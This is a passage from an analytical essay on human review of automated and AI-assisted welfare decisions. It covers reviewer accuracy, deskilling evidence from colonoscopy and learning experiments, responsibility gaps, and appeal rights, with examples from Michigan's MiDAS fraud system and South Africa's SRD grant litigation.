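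A reviewer who sees only a language model's summary is in a weaker position than the Colorado teams or the Allegheny County workers. The Allegheny workers noticed wrong scores because they could open the original records. If a summary leaves out that Mrs Hall can't climb into the bath, it will still read well, and a manager who approves her hours from it can't notice the gap. The value of *c* is close to zero for that kind of error, however careful the manager is. The LSE research on summaries suggests that such gaps may be more common in women's files.

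The social worker who visited Mrs Hall can still correct the summary because she remembers the bath. She is a better reviewer than a more senior colleague who wasn't there, at least until she has visited 20 other people and has to rely on the summary herself. Links from each sentence of a summary to the original notes would help a manager catch invented statements, but they wouldn't show what the model left out. To find that, somebody has to read a sample of the original files in full.

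### Changes that make reviewers better

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's output has measured benefits. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants predicted whether real American defendants had broken the terms of their release. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants without advice scored 0.719. Those who made a prediction first, then saw an algorithm's and could change their own, scored 0.770. An earlier experiment had found that this order gave better results than the other arrangements tested. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so participants would still have predicted better by copying it.

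Seeing the machine's prediction can also make a good judgement worse. In data from the earlier experiment, Noti and Chen found that people's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36 per cent of cases. In about a third of those cases, people made their prediction less accurate after seeing the algorithm's.

Noti and Chen trained a second model to predict when an algorithm's advice about a defendant would be more accurate than a person's first guess, and showed the advice only in those cases, which were 37 per cent of the total. Participants scored 0.781, slightly above the group that always saw the advice, and accepted the advice 74 per cent of the time instead of 31 per cent. They raised fewer false alarms but missed 51 per cent of the defendants who did break the terms of their release, compared with 42 per cent in the group that always saw the advice. An authority that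 copied the idea would have to check which errors it reduced. The participants were untrained members of the public who had no file to read and would never meet the defendants.

If Mrs Hall's caseworker judged first, she would record eight hours before the screen showed six. This would take her extra time, and she might start to guess the software's figure so that she doesn't have to disagree with it.

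The evidence for giving reviewers more time is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on software, and they mention time to inspect the records as one reason why the Allegheny workers did well. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested screens that made people request the software's advice, decide before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but people liked the most effective designs least. These studies don't establish how much more time a benefits caseworker needs, and more time would probably do little for a reviewer who has only the summary to read.

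The strongest evidence from real agencies is that reviewers can improve on a model when they have information it lacks. Such information explains much of the success in Allegheny County and Colorado. It also helps explain why some judges in the bail study did well, although most of the judges had extra information and used it badly. An authority needs to work out which additional facts matter, such as whether Mrs Hall's daughter can lift her, and train its reviewers to look for them and ignore the rest.

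Finally, an authority can slip test cases with known errors into the reviewers' work, using invented applicants so that nobody is harmed. The clearest benefit is that the authority can then measure *c*. If it also adds cases that it knows to be right, it can measure *h* and work out whether review is reducing errors. There is also some evidence that encountering errors makes people check more. In a small laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely. The test cases should include omissions as well as obviously wrong figures, because a caseworker who catches every wrong figure may still approve a file that never mentions the bath.

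## Loss of skill and of the ability to supervise

Test cases show how many errors a caseworker catches now, but that number may fall as she spends more time approving the software's assessments and less time making her own. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task, or to judge whether someone else has done it well, through lack of practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about computer-run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to human operators. The operators' skills fade because they no longer practise the routine work, yet they have to take over from the computer when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

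Watching the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also recognised, long before Green, how hard it is for people to check a machine that outperforms them.

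Suppose software decides 85 of every 100 care applications and passes the other 15 to a caseworker. She used to handle all 100, and she learned from the ordinary ones how much help a person with a stiff hip usually needs. Now she sees only people with unusual combinations of illness, family and housing, and has fewer ordinary cases to compare them with.

The argument is weaker where people often have to step in for the machine. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training. A caseworker also has time to look up the guidance or ring a colleague, whereas some faults in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds.

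### What an authority can lose

The most obvious loss is the ability to do the task. A social worker who hasn't planned anyone's care in three years may be slow and unsure when she has to set Mrs Hall's care hours herself.

Noticing that an AI system's assessment is wrong is a separate ability from carrying out an assessment. A manager who could no longer do one might still see that two hours of care a week is absurd for a man who can't stand up, while a social worker who could do a good one herself might approve a bad one because it reads well. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers to complex or unfamiliar questions well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model's mistakes are often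 as well written as the rest of its text.

A good social worker also sees what matters in a person's situation before anyone asks about it. Mrs Hall says she manages perfectly well, but the social worker notices the dry towel and realises that she has stopped washing and is ashamed of it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral skills, like other skills, need practice, and calls their loss moral deskilling. A worker who reads questions from a screen and types in the answers might gradually stop looking for anything the form doesn't mention.

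Vallor's argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and practice can also harden people. A caseworker with 80 files may have stopped noticing small details on home visits long before her employer bought any software. Researchers could test the argument by showing films of home visits to staff from offices with and without such software and asking what they noticed.

An authority can also lose the capacity to work without the system, even if its remaining staff are all skilled. Suppose it receives 400 applications a week and has 50 assessors, who can each complete 8 a week by hand. With software each can complete 20, so the authority keeps only 20 assessors. Then a court finds the software's formula unlawful, or the supplier withdraws the product. The 20 assessors can complete only 160 applications a week by hand, so the queue grows by 240 a week. The authority can't recruit quickly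 if nobody trains assessors any more, and new staff won't learn much from old files if they contain scores but no reasons. The senior official with the power to switch the system off might therefore leave it running even if she knew it was wrong.

New staff may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She thought such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. A study that compares the same workers before and after the software arrives will miss this loss, because it leaves out everyone who joins later.

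### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

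The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the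 highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen simply because an unusually good period has ended.

The figures for examinations with the tool don't show whether using it made doctors less skilled. In the later period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the tool's benefit because using it had already made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. But the rates with and without the tool would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

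Even if the tool caused the fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors did almost half of the later examinations without the tool, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to the tool may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill, and extra practice might not fix it.

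Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some done before they had a detection tool, some while they used it and some after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

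| | Before the tool | With the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after giving up the tool differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

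*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied one Japanese centre for three years and also found no decline in detection during examinations done without the tool. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study team included developers of the tool.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the tool was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss might therefore be temporary and mainly affect people who keep switching between working with the tool and without it. But the Japanese centre had the tool in only half its rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Experienced professionals may well get worse once they are used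 to a machine's help, but the medical research doesn't show that they usually do.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments avoid the problems of before-and-after comparisons, though they use simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave fraction problems to 585 people. After a short pretest, everyone worked on 11 problems, and about half could consult a language model that already had the solutions. Everyone then did three more problems without it. Those who had had access to the model solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the others. An earlier experiment by the same team had found a much wider gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but the way the team excluded weak participants may have inflated it.

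Most of the loss was among the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked the model for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who had no access to the model. Participants chose how to use the model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the pretest.

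*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who used AI during a learning task scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and had not finished the task significantly faster.

An office could easily overlook this kind of loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to solve logic puzzles, some of them with a simulated AI that revealed part of the solution for a small charge. Once the help was removed, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the cheapest help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none. Those who had used the help also did worse alone than their performance with it available would have predicted. A manager who judges her caseworkers' skill by the work they produce with the software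 could overestimate it in the same way.

In other experiments, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who had AI while studying a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to lift an average student above about 60 per cent of the class. The gain lasted at least a week. It came partly from students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

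About 100 law students at the University of Minnesota took part in a trial that included summarising the law from a set of documents. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early on did better later, even without it. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that the AI had helped them understand the legal framework.

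The results may differ because the AI replaced different parts of the work. People who got the answer to a fraction problem skipped the work that would have taught them how to solve it, while the law students got help with understanding the material and still had to apply it. A tool that writes Mrs Hall's whole assessment gives the caseworker an answer, but she might learn something from one that explains what the guidance says about relatives and leaves her to apply it. The fraction and puzzle experiments took only about an hour or less. All of these studies also tested people who were learning, so they are a better guide to trainees than to caseworkers with 20 years' experience.

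### How much carries over to welfare offices

AUTO-WELF, which carried out fieldwork and workshops in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers feel they are losing specialist knowledge of their field. This finding rests on their own accounts rather than a test of their skills. Huynh cites Swedish research on software that automates routine office tasks, which found that staff were often surprised to have to monitor the software and took on this work without the right skills. This fits Bainbridge's account of people left to do whatever the designers didn't automate.

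The case for expecting deskilling in welfare offices therefore rests mostly on an argument from industry and aviation and on measurements from medicine. Some of it should carry over, because caseworkers also get tired, trust familiar tools and forget what they don't use. But a doctor who removes a growth gets a laboratory report on what it was, while a caseworker who refuses a claim may never hear what happened to the applicant. If skill depends on feedback, caseworkers may have less skill to lose than doctors do.

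The long record of studies comparing experts with formulas supports this doubt, because training and experience made little or no difference to how well people predicted. A caseworker who stops estimating the risk of a fall may therefore lose very little. It would matter more if she became worse at finding facts, in a client's kitchen or on the telephone, or at telling when a rule doesn't fit. Of these experiments, the Minnesota trial is the closest to the work of courts, and it found a gain.

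### What a small loss does to review

As reviewers lose skill, their reviews can start to do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a machine gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers who correct 40 per cent of those errors can wrongly change up to 40 of the 900 right decisions, or 4.4 per cent, before review does net harm. If they correct only 20 per cent of the errors, the limit falls to 20 decisions, or 2.2 per cent.

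If these reviewers have always wrongly overturned 3 per cent of the right decisions, which is 27, they used to cut the total from 100 errors to 87 but now raise it to 107. This assumes that the number of errors they correct has halved. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. After a fall of that size, these reviewers would correct 32 errors and introduce 27, so they would still do slightly more good than harm.

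Better software lowers the limit further:

| Machine's error rate | Limit if reviewers correct 40% of errors | Limit if they correct 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

As an AI system becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer mistakes to learn from. A caseworker who checks 40 files a week would see about four wrong outputs at an error rate of 10 per cent, and fewer than one at 2 per cent.

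A reviewer who has lost confidence in her own judgement may override the AI system less often. She would then reverse fewer correct decisions and fix fewer wrong ones, so her review would have little effect, good or bad. The authority would still be paying for the review and telling applicants that a person had checked their case.

### When losing a skill may not matter

Some skills aren't worth keeping, such as adding up pension contributions on paper. But staff may still need a skill to check work they no longer do themselves. An official who could calculate one fortnight's benefit by hand could have seen what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging. A few such people might be enough for a whole department. To find out whether a skill matters for checking, an authority could give the same faulty outputs to staff who have it and staff who don't. If both groups catch the same errors, and the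 office could run without the skill in an emergency, the authority can stop maintaining it.

Automation might also free caseworkers to spend more time with people, which would give them practice at the part of the job that software does worst. Sandwell's estimate of the time its note-taking tool saved doesn't show how social workers used that time. Huynh cites research by Lindgren, who argues that automation in public offices doesn't free up time as intended, and a study by Curry and colleagues in which experienced social workers reported less contact with clients. Measuring how long staff spend with applicants before and after an office adopts the software would help settle the question. If managers use the saved time to give each worker more files, people like Mrs Hall will not get longer visits.

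There is some good evidence that tools can teach, though it comes mainly from students. The design of the tool seems to matter. Liu and colleagues cite research by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm. In Norway, the less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool but kept no significant gain afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for doctors who had trained with a detection tool, but it covers only six doctors. An authority could learn more by randomly assigning new caseworkers to train with or without its software, then testing them all without it six months later.

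### Ways to keep skill, and what they cost

Every method of maintaining skills costs money each year and helps mainly when the software fails, so it is easy to cut from a budget.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A caseworker could similarly complete one assessment in ten without the software. If an assessment takes five hours by hand and three with the software, the average rises from 3 hours to 3.2, so the authority needs about 7 per cent more of its assessors' time. Applicants in these cases shouldn't get a worse decision for the sake of training, so the caseworker could record her own figure, run the software afterwards, and settle any large difference with a colleague before the letter goes out. This would also give her some feedback, although the software's figure may be wrong. This practice may not be enough by itself, since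 detection fell in Poland among doctors who still did almost half of their examinations unaided.

In blind double-handling, two caseworkers assess the same person without seeing each other's conclusions or the software's. This gives both practice and shows the authority how much its staff disagree. Mrs Hall shouldn't have to explain her incontinence to strangers on two separate days, so both workers would need to visit together and write up their assessments separately. Doing this for 5 per cent of 10,000 applicants, at five hours per extra assessment, would take 2,500 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time posts.

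Rotation would send people who normally review files out on home visits for a few months each year. They would remember what a bad staircase looks like, but applicants would have to get used to different staff. An authority could also bar new staff from using the software until they have done, say, 50 assessments by hand. The Minnesota results suggest that such a ban might hold some trainees back, so the authority should try both ways of training before making the ban a rule.

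Planting known errors in reviewers' work helps keep them alert, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. An authority that uses such test cases should tell its staff that it does, and reveal each one soon after they have dealt with it, so that they don't blame the software for planted errors.

A staffing floor is a minimum number of people kept to do the work by hand. In the example with 400 applications a week, a floor of 50 assessors would let the authority run without its software indefinitely, but it would cancel the saving in salaries. With a floor of 30, the queue would grow by 160 people a week, instead of 240 with the existing 20 assessors. If 100 of the weekly applications are urgent, 13 assessors could deal with those, and the authority might decide that its existing 20 are enough for a short breakdown.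 That would protect applicants only if those 20 can still do an assessment by hand.

Once or twice a year, the authority could rehearse by having an office work for a day without the system. This would show how many assessments the office can complete, which records it can't find and which staff no longer know the guidance. Applicants would wait slightly longer that week, unless staff practised on closed files instead. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and she thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. A rehearsal should therefore teach staff to work through unfamiliar problems as well as to follow the emergency manual.

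## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how it can be challenged

Even well-practised caseworkers will let some wrong decisions through. When an authority wrongly refuses to help Mrs Hall, somebody should have to answer for it, and she needs a way to get the decision changed. If nobody has to answer for errors, the authority has little reason to look for any that people haven't complained about.

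### The responsibility gap

We usually blame people for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what would happen and could have prevented it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and its operator can control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for what they couldn't foresee.

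In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander who sent it out did not pick the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death.

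Much welfare software is too simple for this argument to apply. Robodebt's averaging was easy to understand, and senior officials kept it despite warnings, so they had both knowledge and control. The argument fits language models better, since even their developers can't predict which sentence in Mrs Hall's file a model will misread.

The people who choose a model can find out roughly how often it goes wrong. A director whose system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants can expect about 200 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 applications, even though she can't predict which applicants will be affected. She chose the system, other officials paid for it, and ministers kept it running, so all of them remain answerable for those refusals. If nobody measured the error rate, they are answerable for using the system without checking.

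Someone can be answerable for a wrong decision without being to blame for it. If caseworkers used to refuse 6 per cent of applicants wrongly, the director may have made a good choice. She still owes Mrs Hall an explanation, and the authority owes Mrs Hall the care.

Responsibility for a wrong decision is harder to assign when many people each did a small part of the work. When Australia's employment department kept cancelling payments unlawfully, its policy staff and its lawyers were each relying on the other. This gap in responsibility came from how the department divided its work, and it could have happened with paper files. A department can narrow the gap by making one official responsible for knowing how the whole system works and whether it is lawful.

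### The moral crumple zone

If nobody senior answers for a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and so protects the technology's reputation.

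One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly when they suddenly had to fly by hand. Years of automated flying had given them little practice for this, as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

Suppose Mrs Hall falls in the bath after her caseworker approves six hours of care. The caseworker's name is on the approval, so the authority can easily say that the caseworker should have checked. If she had the notes from the home visit, enough time to read them and the power to change the figure, she shares the responsibility. But if she had 40 files to approve that morning and saw only a summary that left out the bath, most of the responsibility lies with the people who designed her job. The Australian aged-care delegate, who must sign a funding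 level that she can't change, is even less responsible.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, similarly argues that companies expect reviewers to take responsibility for decisions but give them no power over the system. The main example is the people who moderate posts on social networks. Clyde would hold the executives and technologists accountable instead. Clyde also argues that an organisation with enough reviewers to take responsibility for every decision wouldn't need automation, because the reviewers could make the decisions themselves. That argument goes too far, because checking a good draft can take less time than writing one, and the Colorado child-protection teams seem to have decided better with a score than without it.

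### Meaningful human control over a refusal

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The "tracing" condition requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Neither requires a person to approve each decision.

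Joseph, a hypothetical South African with no job, applies for a grant for people who can't support themselves. The grant is limited to people with incomes of R624 a month or less. His sister pays R700 into his account for their mother's medicine, and the software counts the deposit as income and refuses him.

The grant is meant to help people who can't afford food, but the software responded only to the size of a deposit. It would have produced the same result if the R700 had been Joseph's wages, so it fails the tracking condition. Having a clerk approve each refusal wouldn't help if the clerk saw only the same total.

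The refusal may still meet the tracing condition. If an official knew that the check counted every deposit and decided to use it anyway, Joseph can hold that official to account, though he still has no grant. A language model's decision could be correct and still fail the condition. The model might ask Joseph about the deposit and correctly ignore it, while nobody at the agency understood when it was likely to get such cases wrong, so nobody would be prepared when it did.

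The tracking condition also depends on whose reasons count. If ministers wanted a cheap check that kept the number of claims down, the software responded to their reasons very well. For a public benefit, the reasons that count should be its legal purposes.

### What a real appeal requires

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. The respondents, mostly academics and companies, disagreed about what it means to be able to contest an algorithm's decision, but generally expected the same procedures as for decisions made by people. The paper also cites reports of American states that did not tell people about a decision, explained it badly or gave too little information about how to appeal.

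If Mrs Hall is to have a real chance of changing her award, she needs:

- notice of the decision in a form that reaches her, such as a letter and not a message in an online account she has never opened;
- reasons she can use, for example that the formula took off two hours because her daughter visits;
- enough time to understand the letter and collect evidence, even if she is ill that month;
- free help from somebody who knows the scheme;
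- care or payment while she waits;
- a reviewer who can accept new evidence, look at the facts afresh and replace the decision.

Some explanations of algorithms don't help with an appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe software that lists the changes a person could make to get a different result. Mrs Hall might learn from her list that she would get eight hours if her daughter stopped visiting. That is accurate, but it assumes that the formula should count the visits, which she disputes.

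Agencies are probably most reluctant to keep paying people during an appeal, because those who lose may be unable to repay the money. But if payments stop, only people who can live without them can wait for the result. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required states to offer a hearing before stopping a person's welfare payments.

Suppose 500 people appeal against losing £400 a month, each appeal takes three months, and 60 per cent of them win. Paying everyone until their appeals are decided costs £600,000, but the agency owed £360,000 of that to the people who win. The extra cost is £240,000, less whatever the others repay. A new applicant like Mrs Hall has no existing payment to continue, so the authority would have to give her some provisional help instead.

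### How few errors appeals correct

Even a good tribunal can correct only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose an authority wrongly refuses 2,000 people. If 5 per cent of them appeal and 60 per cent of those win, appeals correct 60 errors and leave 1,940.

Several ordinary obstacles can easily combine to produce an appeal rate as low as 5 per cent. The percentages below are invented.

| Stage | Share who get this far from the last stage | People |
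|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | | 2,000 |
| Read the letter | 80% | 1,600 |
| Realise that the decision may be wrong | 50% | 800 |
| Decide to appeal | 25% | 200 |
| Complete the form in time | 50% | 100 |
| Win | 60% | 60 |

If the tribunal never made a mistake, it would correct 100 errors instead of 60. If everyone who decided to appeal had help completing the form, there would be 200 appeals and 120 corrections. Preventing one wrongful refusal in 20 would help 100 people, more than the appeals process does now, and none of them would have to do anything. The authority could find out where people drop out of the appeals process by telephoning a random sample of those it has refused.

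### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. Until August 2015, the agency also let the software find people guilty and set their penalties with no official involved, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

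Huq reports in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that Michigan's software marked 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent and was wrong about roughly 34,000 of them, or about 85 per cent. Michigan law sets large penalties for unemployment fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

Huq calls MiDAS a predictive tool, but the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* describes it as searching for discrepancies in people's records, which sounds more like a rule-based system. Gongwer, a political news service, wrote that the state had never really said whether the software had malfunctioned or people had given it the wrong settings. The public didn't know who was responsible because the state hadn't explained what happened. Officials could presumably have found the answer in the agency's own records, so this is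 not the gap that Matthias described.

One claimant, Lillian Scott, received her last benefit payment in March 2014. The agency decided that she had committed fraud and demanded repayment and penalties, and a state appeals body ruled that she had challenged this too late. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in 2022, but the state's Supreme Court sent the case back. In May 2023, more than nine years after her last payment, judges were still considering whether she could have a hearing. That depended on whether the agency's notices had told her enough and whether she had good cause for a late appeal. A dissenting judge at the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) would have upheld the rulings against her on both points.

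### South Africa's online-only appeal

Joseph's refusal follows the rules of South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for working-age adults who can't support themselves. The grant pays R370 a month, or about 23 US dollars. Published descriptions suggest that the system is rule-based. It checks each applicant against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and checks with the bank how much money the applicant received that month.

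Both checks make predictable mistakes. People stay on the databases after losing the job or leaving the course that put them there, and the bank check counts loans and money held for relatives. Applicants had 90 days to appeal a refusal to an independent tribunal, but only through the electronic platform and without new evidence. Joseph could therefore ask the tribunal to reconsider his R700 but could not explain what the money was for.

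Two campaigning organisations took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. Judge Twala ruled for them on most points in January 2025 (*Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*). He struck down the online-only application, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He also held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the money from Joseph's sister would not count. In his view, the government had used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which was not the purpose of the law.

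The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and argued that widening it would correct wrongful refusals. Twala replied that the delay before an appeal would itself harm applicants. A better check earlier in the process would have spared them the wait.

His order lets people apply at the agency's offices, but it does not mention the rule that they must appeal online. A woman with no smartphone could apply in person and still need to borrow a phone to challenge a refusal.

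The number of people the online system wrongly excluded is hard to establish. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. But the judgment records that the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which must have excluded many people however they applied. The campaigners cited a 2021 research report suggesting that 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified were rejected because of old data.

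The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports both sides' arguments. The Treasury said it could not afford what the campaigners wanted. The social development department said that the online system reached 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do, and that changing the checks would halt payments. *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (SABC News, 2026) reports that the department also told the court applicants could use free call centres and self-help kiosks. The campaigners' lawyer replied that only some offices had kiosks. The court reserved judgment, so it is uncertain whether Twala's order will stand.

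The campaigners' lawyer also told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99 per cent of them. If so, about 10,000 succeed. The refusal rate could be that high because hardly any appellants qualify, or because the tribunal sees only the same faulty records. If even one in ten appellants were entitled to the grant, at least 90,000 a month would wrongly lose. The government could estimate how many do by telephoning a random thousand people whose appeals had failed and checking their circumstances.

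### When appeals add errors

Huq warns that an appeal to a person may add more errors than it removes. The earlier example left out the 8,000 people the authority rightly refused. If 5 per cent of them (400 people) also appeal and 20 per cent of those win, appeals would correct 60 wrongful refusals but create 80 wrongful grants, a net increase of 20 errors. The authority should still allow appeals if it considers a wrongful refusal more than about 1.33 times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

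Huq's evidence comes largely from the research Meehl began, where the experts had few useful facts that the formulas lacked. People who appeal often dispute a past fact, such as what a deposit was for, and they may have evidence the software never saw. The research is therefore a better guide to appeals where the reviewer only rereads the file than to appeals where the reviewer hears from someone like Joseph.

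The danger also depends on how accurate the first decision was. Of every 1,000 people MiDAS accused, about 850 were innocent. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each would clear 425 of the innocent and 75 of the guilty, cutting errors from 850 to 500. Huq reports that about 44 per cent of fraud findings were false when people worked with MiDAS. He considers this little better than a coin toss, but it is about half the rate for the software alone. The comparison is rough because the staff may have handled different kinds of claims.

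Huq would rely on compulsory audits of the whole system instead of individual appeals. An audit can find errors affecting people who never complain, but it doesn't get anyone the money they are owed unless the agency then reopens their cases.

### Group claims and reopened cases

In a group claim, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They can share the cost of lawyers, demand the agency's internal documents and include people who never appealed. Grant Bauserman and two others brought such a claim against Michigan's unemployment agency in 2015. They alleged that the agency had used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without a fair process, then taken their wages and tax refunds.

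In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they could seek damages. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that when the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Victims can claim from the state without proving which official knew what, which largely solves the responsibility gap for them. But taxpayers fund the damages, so no official necessarily has to answer for the wrong decisions.

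The claim was slow and left many people out. Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reported that it could cover as many as 40,000 people. MiDAS had been in use since October 2013, but according to the State of Michigan (2022), a filing deadline excluded anyone from whom the agency had first collected money before 9 March 2015. A court approved a settlement in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts it at $20 million for about 3,000 people, or nearly $6,700 each on average. Others may have got their money back in other ways.

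The South African organisations sued in the public interest, so Joseph could have benefited from the case without joining it. If Twala's order survives, it will change how the agency treats future applicants, but it does not require the agency to find and pay the people it wrongly refused in the past.

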